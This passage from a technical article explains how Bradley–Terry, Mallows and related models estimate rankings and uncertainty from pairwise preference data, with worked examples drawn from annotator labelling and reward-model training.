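instead of the log-likelihood alone. The second term is a penalty that grows as scores move away from zero, and a larger $\lambda$ holds them closer together. An alternative with a similar effect is to add a small number of imaginary wins to each side of a comparison. Adding half a win to each side turns 10–0 into 10.5–0.5, so the odds become 21 to 1.

The drawback is that the odds now depend on how much the prior adds, most of all where the data are weakest. Adding a tenth of a win instead of a half raises the odds for the 10–0 pair from 21:1 to 101:1. For the 8–2 pair, the same change raises the odds only from 3.4 to 3.9, both close to the original 4.

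Adding the same number of wins to both sides of every possible pair can change the ranking, depending on the number added. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives an example with four options. Option 1 beat option 2 by 2 to 1, option 4 beat option 3 by 2 to 1, and option 1 won its only comparison with option 4. Adding 0.1 wins gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3, whereas adding 0.5 gives 1, 4, 2, 3. Yan's solution is to add wins only to pairs that were compared. The order then stays at 1, 2, 4, 3 for all six additions that Yan tried, from 0.001 to 2. But option 1's estimated chance of beating option 4 still falls from 99.9% with the smallest addition to 60% with the largest, so a stable order does not mean that the data determine the probabilities.

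If the comparison graph is disconnected, the relative scores of items in different pieces depend entirely on the prior. The penalty above makes the scores in each piece average zero. For example, if annotators compared ten excellent replies only with each other and ten terrible replies only with each other, both sets would have the same average score, and the software would still output a single ranking of all twenty.

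### How uncertain the 93% was

For a single pair with $w$ wins and $l$ losses, the estimated score gap is $\log(w/l)$, and its variance is approximately $1/w+1/l$. On the chain, each gap depends on separate answers, so the variances add.

| Pair | Result | Estimated gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8–2 | 1.39 | 0.625 |
| B over C | 6–4 | 0.41 | 0.417 |
| C over D | 7–3 | 0.85 | 0.476 |
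| A over D | inferred | 2.64 | 1.52 |

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the standard error is the square root of the variance:

$$2.64\pm1.96\sqrt{1.52}\;\approx\;0.22\ \text{to}\ 5.05.$$

Converting the two ends back into probabilities gives a range of about 56% to 99%. This is fairly strong evidence that A would beat D more often than not, but the size of A's advantage is very uncertain.

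We can also use the variance to test D's 6–4 win more fairly. The gap implied by the ten new answers is 2.2 standard errors from the predicted gap, after allowing for uncertainty in both. If the model were correct, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 3% of the time. This is still a reason to suspect that the Bradley–Terry model does not fit these annotators, but it is not proof. The calculation is rough because the bell-curve approximation is not very accurate with ten answers per pair.

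For graphs with more than one path, an analogy with electrical circuits does the bookkeeping. Treat each link as a resistor with resistance

$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{m_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})},$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$. The variance of the gap between two options is then approximately the resistance of the whole circuit between them. Resistors in a row add up, which reproduces the sum in the table. Parallel paths lower the resistance. On the chain, the gap between A and C has a variance of 1.04, giving A anywhere from a 45% to a 98% chance. Adding the A–D link cuts the variance to 0.41 and moves the interval to between 26% and 81%. Both intervals include 50%, so in neither case do the answers settle which of the two is better.

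In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove that this works for large graphs of almost any shape. Their bound on the error for a pair has one term for the resistance between the two options and another for how well connected the whole graph is. When the first term is much larger than the second, the usual confidence interval is valid for a pair chosen in advance, but not necessarily for one chosen because it looks the most striking in the results.

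*Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (Han, Tang and Xu, 2024) gives a simpler formula, in which the variance of an option's score is 1 divided by the sum of $p(1-p)$ over only that option's comparisons. This holds when there are many options and each has enough comparisons, spread fairly evenly. For A and D on the chain, the formula gives a variance of 1.10 instead of 1.52 because it leaves out the link between B and C.

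### Which pairs to compare, and how many

Which pairs we compare can matter more than how many comparisons we make. With 100 equally good options and 990 comparisons, we could arrange the options in a line and compare each neighbouring pair ten times. The estimated score gap between the two ends would then have a standard error of 6.3, too large for the estimate to be useful. If we instead compared one option ten times with each of the other 99, forming a star, no gap would have a standard error above 0.9. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) gives an error bound that, with a fixed number of comparisons per compared pair, grows with the square root of the number of options for a line but stays roughly constant for a star. Gyarmati and colleagues also found that the star is the best way to connect up to six options using the fewest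 possible pairs.

Spreading the comparisons evenly over all pairs does better still, with a standard error of about 0.6, because half the effort in a star goes to the central option. Both designs avoid a bottleneck. If annotators compare options thoroughly within two groups of 50 but compare only one pair across the groups, ten times, the standard error of the gap between any two options in different groups is at least 0.6, however many answers there are within the groups. These errors are also shared. If the two options in that pair are equally good but happen to split 8–2, the estimates will raise one whole group relative to the other.

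Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, turn this into a general bound. For $d$ options and $n$ comparisons, the expected total squared error of the scores satisfies

$$E\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\hat s_i-s_i)^2\;\le\; C\,\frac{d}{\lambda_2\,n}.$$

Here $\lambda_2$ is the spectral gap of the comparison graph, which is zero if the graph is disconnected and small if removing a few links would disconnect it. When every pair receives the same share of comparisons, $\lambda_2=2/(d-1)$, so the bound on the average squared error per option is roughly proportional to $d/n$. Accuracy then depends on the number of comparisons per option, $n/d$, and the fraction of possible pairs that annotators have seen hardly matters. Shah and colleagues prove that no method or choice of pairs can improve on the $d/n$ rate by more than a constant factor.

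The constant $C$ grows quickly with the range of the scores. A pair that splits 99 to 1 provides only about a twenty-fifth as much information about its score gap as an evenly matched pair, because $p(1-p)$ is so much smaller. Shah and colleagues must therefore assume a known limit on the scores, and they show that the worst-case error is unbounded without one. Bong and Rinaldo remove this assumption by weighting each link by $p(1-p)$. Their result depends on the gaps between options that annotators actually compare, so the estimates can still be accurate when the best and worst options are very far apart, as long as enough comparisons between closer options connect them.

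If each pair of the $d$ options has the same chance of being compared, the graph is likely to be disconnected when that chance is below $\log d/d$. For 1,000 options, this threshold is about seven comparisons per option, and all 1,000 data sets that Han and colleagues simulated at that level for their 2020 paper failed Ford's condition. They proved that all the estimates converge to the true values if the chance is at least $(\log d)^3/d$, and later work has lowered the requirement to a constant multiple of the threshold. Convergence can be slow, though. In Han and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 equally strong options and about 330 comparisons each, the worst estimate of an option's strength was still wrong by 48% on average.

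### Why an answer is missing

All of these results assume that the recorded answers are a fair sample of the answers annotators would give. Missing comparisons do not bias the likelihood if the choice of each pair depends only on data already recorded. The probability of the whole data set is then

$$\prod_k P(\text{pair}_k\mid\text{earlier answers})\times P(\text{answer}_k\mid\text{pair}_k).$$

The first factor does not contain the scores, so it has no effect on which scores fit best. A developer can stop comparing a response that keeps losing, or use most of the comparisons on close contests, and still fit the model in the usual way. The error bounds require stricter assumptions. Shah and colleagues, for example, assume that the list of pairs was fixed before any answers were collected, so their guarantees may not hold when earlier results affect which pairs are compared next.

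Missing comparisons bias Bradley–Terry scores when the chance of recording an answer depends on the answer. If half of an option's losses go unrecorded but all its wins are recorded, its odds of winning appear twice as high as they are, so an even contest looks like a 67% chance of winning. Collecting more data in the same way makes the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it. The error also affects estimates for pairs that were never compared directly, if the chain of comparisons linking them includes the biased one.

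A common form of quality control causes a bias of this kind. Suppose two annotators judge each pair independently and the developer discards the pair whenever they disagree. If 70% of annotators prefer X to Y, both will choose X with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both will choose Y with probability 0.3² = 0.09. The other 42% of cases disappear. Among those that remain, X wins 0.49/0.58, or 84% of the time. In general the rule squares the odds:

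$$\frac{p^2}{(1-p)^2}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

A score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so keeping only the comparisons on which two annotators agree doubles every gap. If three annotators must all agree, every gap triples and a 70% preference appears as 93%.

If two annotators judge every comparison and the developer discards those on which they disagree, the ranking stays the same on average, but the probabilities are wrong. Halving the scores would correct them. Applying this rule to only some pairs is worse because it can reverse the order. Suppose X beats H 65% of the time and Y beats H 60% of the time. If one annotator judges each comparison of X with H, but two judge each comparison of Y with H and the developer discards disagreements, Y appears to win 69% of the time and moves above X. Keeping both annotators' answers, even when they conflict, avoids the problem. Discarding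 ties under Davidson's model has no such effect.

### Reward models have almost no graph

Reward-model data rarely compare responses across prompts, so the comparison graph has a separate piece for every prompt, often with just two responses and a single judgement. If each response had its own score, Ford's condition would fail on every such two-response prompt, and the preferred response's score would end up infinitely far above the rejected one's.

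Shared features can substitute for missing comparisons. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features, one for refusing and one for including a warning. On some prompts, refusals beat plain answers by 8 to 2, and on others, answers with a warning beat plain answers by 6 to 4. The fitted weights are log 4 and log 1.5, so a refusal should beat an answer with a warning at odds of 4/1.5, or 73% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. The arithmetic and the way uncertainty adds up are the same as on a chain, but with kinds of response in place of individual responses. With ten comparisons of each type, the 95% interval runs from 26% to 95%.

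Some risk of infinite scores remains when a neural network computes them. Butler and Whelan treat the Bradley–Terry model as a case of logistic regression, where the estimates are infinite if some set of weights puts the winner ahead in every comparison. A large neural network can often fit every label in its training data, and the loss then keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow. Ending the training early or penalising large weights limits these gaps as a prior would, and so also affects how confident the model's predictions are.

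Features also introduce an error that the usual interval does not measure. Suppose 90 comparisons concern dangerous requests, where annotators prefer a refusal 80% of the time, and 10 concern harmless requests, where they prefer one only 10% of the time. Refusals win 73 of the 100 comparisons. A model whose only feature is whether the response refuses will predict a 73% preference for refusal on every request, including the harmless ones. Its 95% interval runs from about 63% to 81%, and more data in the same proportions would narrow it around 73%, even though the rate for harmless requests is 10%. A second feature that marks refusals of harmless requests would remove the error, but the estimate for those requests would then depend on ten comparisons.

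## How the Mallows model fills in incomplete rankings

The Bradley–Terry model pools all the answers, so thirty comparisons produce the same scores whether one person made them or thirty people did. The Mallows model instead assumes that each annotator has a complete ranking of the options in mind, and that these rankings scatter around a central ranking, $\sigma$. A few answers from one annotator are therefore evidence about that annotator's whole ranking, including pairs they never judged.

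Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, write the probability that an annotator has the ranking $r$ as

$$P(r)=\frac{\varphi^{\,d(r,\sigma)}}{Z},\qquad Z=(1+\varphi)(1+\varphi+\varphi^2)\cdots(1+\varphi+\dots+\varphi^{m-1}).$$

Here $d(r,\sigma)$ is the Kendall distance, the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently, and $m$ is the number of options. Each reversed pair multiplies the probability by the dispersion, $\varphi$. Nearly everyone has the central ranking when $\varphi$ is close to 0, and all rankings are equally likely when it is 1. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

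With three options, a central ranking of A, B, C and $\varphi=0.5$, the constant is 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625.

| Ranking | Kendall distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8/21 = 0.38 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4/21 = 0.19 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4/21 = 0.19 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2/21 = 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2/21 = 0.10 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/21 = 0.05 |

Adding up the probabilities of the rankings that put A above B gives 14/21, or 0.67. A is above C with probability 16/21, or 0.76, because they are further apart in the central ranking. Neighbours in the central ranking keep their order with probability $1/(1+\varphi)$, however many other options there are. A Mallows model has only one dispersion for the whole ranking, so A must be above B with the same probability as B is above C, 0.67. A Bradley–Terry model can put A far ahead of B and B barely ahead of C.

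### Building a ranking by insertion

Listing every ranking is impossible for more than a few options, but there is a quick way to draw one at random. Lu and Boutilier credit it to Doignon and colleagues (2004), who called it repeated insertion. Start with an empty list and add the options in the order of the central ranking. Each new option most likely goes at the bottom, and every place further up is less likely by a factor of $\varphi$. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) gives the probabilities for the option that enters in step $a$, from the top place to the bottom one:

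$$\frac{\varphi^{a-1}}{1+\varphi+\dots+\varphi^{a-1}},\ \dots,\ \frac{\varphi}{1+\varphi+\dots+\varphi^{a-1}},\ \frac{1}{1+\varphi+\dots+\varphi^{a-1}}.$$

In the example, A enters first. B goes below A with probability 2/3 and above it with probability 1/3. C then goes last with probability 4/7, in the middle with probability 2/7 and first with probability 1/7. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is 2/3 × 4/7 = 8/21, as in the table. The procedure works because an option that enters $k$ places above the bottom reverses $k$ pairs, and the denominators of all the steps multiply to $Z$.

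### Why this differs from independent comparisons

Mallows explained the model with a different procedure. A judge compares every pair and gets each comparison wrong with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The judge keeps the answers if they form a ranking, but discards them all and starts again if they contain a loop. Lu and Boutilier show that this procedure gives the formula above with $\varphi=p/(1-p)$.

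For $\varphi=0.5$, the error rate is one in three. The judge gets all three comparisons right with probability 8/27, and the answers form a loop with probability 6/27. Discarding the loops raises the probability of getting all three right to 8/21. It also raises the probability of ranking A above C from 0.67 to 0.76, because two thirds of the discarded loops had C above A.

Unlike the simple noise model from the first section, the Mallows model discards any attempt that contains a loop. With ten options and the same error rate, only about one attempt in 280,000 would have no loops, so nobody could form a ranking this way in practice. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, call the Mallows procedure "somewhat unrealistic" and study a version that keeps the loops.

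The difference grows with the number of options. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2018) points out that the central ranking's best option also comes first in a Mallows ranking with a probability that does not shrink to zero as options are added. For $\varphi=0.5$, this probability stays above one half. With one independent comparison per pair, the chance that the best option has the most wins shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Independent comparisons can contain many loops, whereas a single Mallows ranking already resembles the central ranking.

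### The best-fitting centre is a Kemeny ranking

Suppose $n$ annotators each give a complete ranking, independently of one another. The probability of all their rankings together is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\varphi^{\,d(r_k,\sigma)}}{Z}=\frac{\varphi^{\,d(r_1,\sigma)+\dots+d(r_n,\sigma)}}{Z^n}.$$

The constant $Z$ does not depend on which ranking is the centre, since changing the centre only relabels the options. For any $\varphi$ between 0 and 1, the probability is therefore highest when the sum in the exponent is lowest. That sum counts how many times people's rankings order a pair differently from $\sigma$, so the maximum likelihood centre is the Kemeny ranking. According to Lu and Boutilier, the Marquis de Condorcet proved this for three options in 1785 and Peyton Young extended it to any number in 1995.

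With the centre fixed, the best $\varphi$ makes the expected distance from the centre equal to the average distance in the data. This estimate tends to make annotators look more alike than they are. Tang (2019) proves in *Mallows Ranking Models* that the maximum likelihood estimate of the concentration $\theta=-\log\varphi$ is too high on average for any number of rankings. For example, with only one ranking, the best fit puts the centre at that ranking and sets $\varphi$ to 0, which means no disagreement.

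The three annotators from the first section, who ranked the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, are a harder case. Each of these rankings contradicts four of the annotators' pairwise preferences, and every other ranking contradicts five, so the three tie as the best centre. The average distance is 4/3, which gives $\varphi\approx0.83$. The fitted model is therefore close to random ordering, even though each annotator's opinion is firm and consistent.

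Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus ranking under the exponential model*, show that a single Mallows model cannot do better because its fit depends only on the share of annotators who rank each option above each other option. If half of a population ranks the options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone ranked at random, so the fitted dispersion is 1 in both cases. Separating the two groups requires a mixture of several Mallows models, each with its own centre.

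### When the centre is hard to find

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, but some data sets are much easier than others. Meilă and colleagues search for the central ranking from the top down. They score each candidate for first place by adding up the shares of annotators who ranked each of the other options above it. The program extends the partial ranking with the lowest score and ignores any branch that cannot lead to the lowest total. For ten options, it could need as few as 54 partial rankings, compared with 3.6 million complete ones. It comes close to this when the annotators' rankings cluster tightly, because the right choice at each step then scores much lower than the alternatives. If annotators split almost evenly on most pairs, the scores barely differ and the search can become unmanageable.

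Braverman and Mossel prove a more general result for rankings drawn from a Mallows model. Each option's average position across the annotators is, with high probability, close to its position in the true centre, and the gap shrinks with more annotators. They also show that the maximum likelihood centre is near the true one. A program can therefore start from the average positions and search only orders in which no option moves more than $k$ places. The search time is proportional to the number of options but grows exponentially with $k$, so it helps to have many annotators or a low dispersion. The guarantee does not cover annotators who split into camps, since their rankings do not come from a single Mallows model.

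### Working out the rest of an annotator's ranking

Annotators rarely rank everything. Lu and Boutilier's method for incomplete answers has three steps.

1. Add whatever follows logically from the annotator's answers. If they put C above B and B above A, they must also put C above A. Mathematicians call the result the transitive closure.
2. List the complete rankings that agree with all of these preferences.
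3. Rule out every other ranking and scale up the Mallows probabilities of the remaining ones until they add up to 1.

Suppose an annotator in the three-option example says only that B beats A. Three rankings agree with this: B, A, C (weight 4); B, C, A (weight 2); and C, B, A (weight 1). Their probabilities become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Only the first has A above C, so the probability that this annotator prefers A to C falls from 0.76 to 0.57. The probability that they prefer B to C rises from 0.67 to 0.86. These probabilities change because the annotator's answer contradicts the central ranking, which suggests that they rate A lower or B higher than most people do.

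Under a Bradley–Terry model with known scores, the two answers would be independent, so an annotator who has just preferred B to A is exactly as likely as anyone else to prefer A to C. If the scores are unknown, the first answer changes the estimated scores, but these apply to every annotator.

What the Mallows model infers about the centre also depends on which annotator gave each answer. Suppose that $\varphi$ is 0.5, all six possible centres are equally likely beforehand, and the data are two answers, A over B and B over C. If one annotator gave both answers, that person's ranking must be A, B, C, and the probability that the centre has A above C is 0.76. If two annotators gave one answer each, the probability is 0.69. A Bradley–Terry model treats both cases the same way because it does not use the annotators' identities.

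A Bradley–Terry model would share this advantage if it gave every annotator a separate set of scores, centred on shared ones, because it could then use each answer to help predict that annotator's next one. Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2017), in *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data*, built such a model after a referee suggested it. They say that it did poorly against their Mallows model on some kinds of data, but describe the comparison as work in progress.

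### Two ways to do it with many options

With ten options, a single answer still leaves 1.8 million possible rankings. Lu and Boutilier prove that calculating the probability of an annotator's answers is #P-hard, so it is thought to be even harder than finding a Kemeny ranking. At $\varphi=1$, for instance, the calculation amounts to counting all the rankings that agree with the answers.

Lu and Boutilier therefore draw a sample of complete rankings instead. Their sampler, AMP, uses repeated insertion but puts each option only where the annotator's answers allow. If an annotator said that B beats A, AMP puts B above A and can then put C anywhere, which gives exactly the 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 found above. If the annotator had said that C beats A, the probabilities would be wrong. AMP inserts B without taking the answer about C into account, so it produces the ranking C, A, B two thirds of the time,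 when the correct figure is 40%. Lu and Boutilier found AMP very close to the correct distribution in their experiments, prove that it is exact for several common types of data, such as star ratings, and offer slower samplers that correct the error in other cases. To fit the model, they fill in everyone's rankings using the current centre and dispersion, refit both to the completed rankings, and repeat. They report reasonable running times with hundreds of options and thousands of users.

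Lu and Boutilier's method outputs a single centre with no indication of how certain it is. Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014) criticise this in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* and treat the centre as unknown too. Their program makes small random changes to the centre and the dispersion while holding the completed rankings fixed, then makes small random changes to each annotator's completed ranking within the limits set by their answers. As it repeats these two steps, the share of time it spends on a given centre approaches that centre's probability given the data. A user can then estimate the probability that one option is above another in the central ranking, like the 0.69 and 0.76 above, or that an option is among the top five.

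This approach needs a prior for the centre. Vitelli and colleagues make all centres equally likely, but note that a prior favouring a particular ranking would have the same effect as one more annotator who gave that ranking. The imaginary wins in the Bradley–Terry model have a similar role. Vitelli and colleagues also prove that leaving out options nobody has ranked doesn't change the most probable order of the rest. Crispino and colleagues, who extend this method, assume that each annotator received a random set of pairs. If people skip the pairs they find difficult, the completed rankings will still be biased.

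### When annotators rank only what they see

Lu and Boutilier's method assumes that an annotator who sees two options has a ranking of all the options. That is plausible for films or political parties, but less so for AI responses, because the annotator has usually never seen the other responses.

*Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos, 2020) drops this assumption. In its selective Mallows model, an annotator receives a subset of the options and produces a Mallows ranking of that subset, centred on their order in $\sigma$. The chance of an error depends on how far apart two options are within the subset, so unseen options have no effect. If the subset contains only A and C, they are neighbours, and the probability of preferring A is 0.67 instead of 0.76.

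When every subset is a pair, the selective model becomes the simple noise model, with each answer correct with probability $1/(1+\varphi)$. We can try it on the chain A–B–C–D from the earlier sections. The order A, B, C, D contradicts 9 of the 30 answers, so the estimated error rate is 0.3 and $\varphi$ is 0.43. If all 24 orders are equally likely beforehand and $\varphi$ stays at this value, the centre has A above D with probability 0.88. The chance that the next annotator prefers A to D is then only

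$$0.88\times0.7+0.12\times0.3\approx0.65.$$

The Bradley–Terry model gave 93% from the same thirty answers. The selective model gives a lower figure because no pair can exceed 70%, however far apart the two options are. It also makes D's later 6–4 win over A less surprising than it was under Bradley–Terry, with about a 14% chance of a result at least that good for D.

The chain can't show which prediction is better, since 8–2, 6–4 and 7–3 are all ordinary results for pairs with a true rate of 70%. But a constant error rate is hard to believe in general. It implies that an annotator is as likely to prefer bomb-making instructions to a polite refusal as to confuse two refusals that differ by a few words. The selective model also can't use an annotator's ranking of one subset to infer their preferences in another, because it treats each ranked subset as a separate draw. It is most useful when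 annotators rank several options at once, since one ranking of five replies contains ten comparisons with no loops among them. Its guarantees require every pair to appear together in at least one subset, which the chain does not satisfy.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Lu and Boutilier assume that no annotator's answers form a loop. If an annotator's answers did, no complete ranking would agree with them, and the data would have probability zero. But real annotators often contradict themselves. Crispino and colleagues report an experiment in which 46 listeners heard pairs of synthetic sounds and chose the one that more strongly suggested human movement. Each listener judged a random 30 of the 66 possible pairs of 12 sounds, and 37 of the 46 listeners gave answers that contained a loop.

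Their solution is to separate what an annotator prefers from what they report. Each listener has a hidden ranking that follows the Mallows model, and each answer reverses it with a small probability $\varepsilon$. If the ranking $r$ contradicts $g(r)$ of an annotator's $M$ answers, the probability of those answers is

$$\sum_{r}P(r)\;\varepsilon^{\,g(r)}(1-\varepsilon)^{M-g(r)}.$$

The sum now covers all rankings, because an answer that contradicts a ranking makes it less likely without ruling it out. In the three-option example, suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and an annotator says that B beats A. There is an 18% chance that this answer was a mistake, so the probability that they prefer A to C falls to 0.62 instead of 0.57. If an annotator says that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the most likely explanation is that their ranking is A, B, C and the last answer was a mistake. The probability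 of that ranking rises from 0.38 to 0.62.

Even careful listeners with real preferences could contradict themselves. A rough calculation suggests that if every listener had a firm ranking and slipped on 10% of their answers, about three quarters would still produce at least one loop of three sounds, because 30 answers each leave many opportunities for a loop.

A constant error rate has the same weakness here as in the selective model, so Crispino and colleagues also offer a version in which slips are more likely between options that are close in the annotator's own ranking:

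$$\log\frac{P(\text{slip})}{1-P(\text{slip})}=-\beta_0-\beta_1\,\frac{k-1}{m-2},$$

where $k$ is the number of places between the two options. With 12 sounds, $\beta_0=1$ and $\beta_1=3$, a listener would reverse neighbours 27% of the time but the best and worst sounds only 2% of the time. This is closer to Bradley–Terry, except that the distance is in ranks and differs from one annotator to the next.

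Both versions need a long computation, and the original method has to start it again when new data arrive. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (Sørensen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps many candidate values of the centre, dispersion and error rate, each with its own simulated set of completed rankings. When new answers arrive, the program gives more weight to the candidates that predicted them well. Sørensen and colleagues demonstrate the method on 68 Formula 1 races from 2022 to 2024, ranking the 16 drivers who finished at least 50 of them and updating after each race. The method assumes that each annotator supplies data only once, but in labelling work annotators usually come back with more answers. Sørensen and colleagues also concede that a true ranking behind every person's answers is a "mathematical idealization", since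 psychologists have found cyclic preferences that are not caused by mistakes.

### The same dispersion means different things

A dispersion of 0.5 may sound like a moderate amount of disagreement, but how much it implies depends on the number of options. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, use a known formula for the expected Kendall distance from the centre:

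$$E[d]=\frac{m\varphi}{1-\varphi}-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{i\,\varphi^i}{1-\varphi^i}.$$

For $\varphi=0.5$ it gives the following values.

| Options | Pairs | Expected reversed pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 30% |
| 10 | 45 | 7.3 | 16% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 97 | 2% |

For a fixed $\varphi$, the number of reversed pairs grows roughly in proportion to the number of options, but the total number of pairs grows with the square of the number of options, so the share of reversed pairs falls. With 100 options, two annotators would agree on nearly every pair. If a developer estimated $\varphi$ from prompts with three replies and used it to simulate annotators ranking ten, the simulated annotators would be far too consistent. Keeping 30% of pairs reversed with ten options would require raising $\varphi$ to about 0.73.

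Boehmer and colleagues trace the problem to how the standard model adds options. A new option joins at the bottom of the central ranking and leaves the others as they were, but in practice a new reply could land anywhere. The effect of removing an option likewise depends on its position. If C drops out of the three-option example, A still beats B with probability 0.67, but if B drops out, A beats C with probability 0.76, and a Mallows model of that pair would need a $\varphi$ of 0.31. The researchers recommend fixing the expected share of reversed pairs rather than $\varphi$, then calculating $\varphi$ from it, and they find that real rankings behave more like this version. The problem also casts doubt on many published experiments that test ranking methods on simulated data with a fixed $\varphi$.

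### Learning what counts as distance

A Mallows model can use distances other than Kendall's. Crispino and colleagues compare the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 5, 2, 3, 4, 1. These rankings disagree on seven of the ten pairs, so their Kendall distance is 70% of the maximum. The Cayley distance, which is the fewest swaps needed to turn one ranking into the other, is only 25% of its maximum because one swap is enough. The Kendall distance makes more sense for preferences here, since one person's favourite is the other's last choice.

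Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, estimate the distance from the data. They replace the Kendall distance with

$$d_\alpha(r,\sigma)=\sum_{i}|r(i)-\sigma(i)|^{\alpha},$$

where $r(i)$ is the position of option $i$ in ranking $r$. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how heavily the model penalises long moves compared with short ones. They first find the centre using $\alpha=1$, which is a matching problem that computers solve quickly, and prove that with enough complete rankings this gives the right centre whatever the true exponent is. They then choose $\alpha$ and the dispersion together, so that the expected distances match the observed ones.

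On rankings from American college sports, the fitted exponent was about 1.09 for basketball and 0.44 for football. In the basketball model, the penalty for moving a team ten places is about 12 times the penalty for moving it one place. In the football model it is less than three times as large, so large upsets are relatively more common. Alimohammadi and Asgari also report a consistently better fit than the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry to full rankings that has a separate score for every team. Their proof that the computation stays efficient covers only exponents of 1 or more, so it does not apply to the football model.

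One of their objections to the Kendall distance is that it treats swapping the top two search results the same as swapping the 91st and 92nd. Their own formula has the same problem, even with the learned exponent, because both swaps move two options by one place. An older extension, which Meilă and colleagues fit, addresses this by giving each position in the central ranking its own dispersion. The model can then represent annotators who agree closely on the best few options but disagree widely about the rest.

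## When probabilistic models rank better than counting and voting rules

The Bradley–Terry and Mallows models estimate quantities that a count of wins doesn't, such as how often annotators would prefer one option to another. But they often rank the options in exactly the same order as the count, and whether they produce a better ranking depends mainly on which pairs annotators compared.

### When every pair gets the same number of comparisons

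If annotators compare every pair equally often, ranking by Bradley–Terry score and ranking by win count give the same result. This follows from the condition that each option's expected wins equal its observed wins. With $m$ comparisons per pair, the total wins $w_i$ of option $i$ satisfy

$$w_i=m\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

If two options faced the same opponents equally often, the one with the higher score has a better chance against every third option and a better than even chance against the other. Its expected wins are therefore higher, so its observed wins must be higher too. This remains true with the usual penalty on large scores, and it can hold for some pairs even when the rest of the schedule is uneven.

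When every pair is compared equally often, the model still adds probabilities and intervals, but counting wins is enough to get the order. In *DashArena* (2026), a test of how well eight AI models build interactive data dashboards, an AI judge supplied 3,325 of the 3,360 comparisons needed to cover all 28 pairs on all 120 tasks. Bradley–Terry, Thurstone's model and average win rates gave exactly the same order. *DashArena* treats this as a sign that the ranking is robust, but with so few comparisons missing, win rates were almost certain to give the same order as Bradley–Terry. The agreement with Thurstone's model is slightly more informative, because Thurstone scores do not depend on total wins alone.

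### What counting can guarantee

A random schedule is only roughly even, but Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that win counts still do well on one. Suppose there are $n$ options and $r$ possible comparisons of each pair, each of which takes place with probability $p$. The task is to find the best $k$ options, meaning those with the highest average probability of winning,

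$$\tau_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}M_{ij},$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$, and $M_{ii}$ counts as 1/2. This is essentially the Borda score. The difficulty depends on the gap $\Delta_k=\tau_{(k)}-\tau_{(k+1)}$ between the last option that belongs in the top $k$ and the first that does not. If

$$\Delta_k\ge 8\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{npr}},$$

the $k$ options with the most wins are the wrong set with probability at most $1/n^{14}$. This holds for any probabilities $M_{ij}$, even ones that contain cycles. If the gap can be as small as one seventh of the same square root, every method fails at least one time in seven in the worst case, even when the answers really do follow the Bradley–Terry model.

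Shah and Wainwright call win counts optimal up to constant factors, but the gap between options that their guarantee requires is 56 times the lower limit for any method. Because the number of comparisons appears under a square root, a better method could in principle need only about 1/3,000 as many. With 100 options and 1,000 comparisons of each, the guarantee requires a gap of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the lower limit is 0.01. The theorem shows how the required number of comparisons grows, but not whether counting is as accurate as a fitted model on a particular data set.

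Shah and Wainwright also tested win counts against Spectral MLE, a method Chen and Suh (2015) designed to find the top options under the Bradley–Terry model. It computes rough scores and then adjusts them one at a time by maximum likelihood. Each simulation had 500 options, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a top 125 to find. Both methods were right every time when the data followed Bradley–Terry or Thurstone's model. Spectral MLE failed to find the top 125 when Shah and Wainwright added an option that always beat the best quarter of the field and always lost to everything else. It also often failed when the answers came from two groups of people with opposite preferences. Win counts succeeded in all these cases and ran about 100,000 times faster.

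These failures came from the way Spectral MLE approximates the maximum likelihood scores, and are not evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. Because every pair had the same number of comparisons, the exact scores would have produced the same order as the win counts.

Shah and Wainwright found that win counts also identified the top quarter of items with consistently fewer errors than Spectral MLE on three sets of real comparisons, each with 8 to 16 items and known right answers. Online workers judged which distance between cities was greater, which piano key was higher and which text had more spelling mistakes, and got 17%, 20% and 40% of the comparisons wrong, respectively.

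### Where the schedule distorts the count

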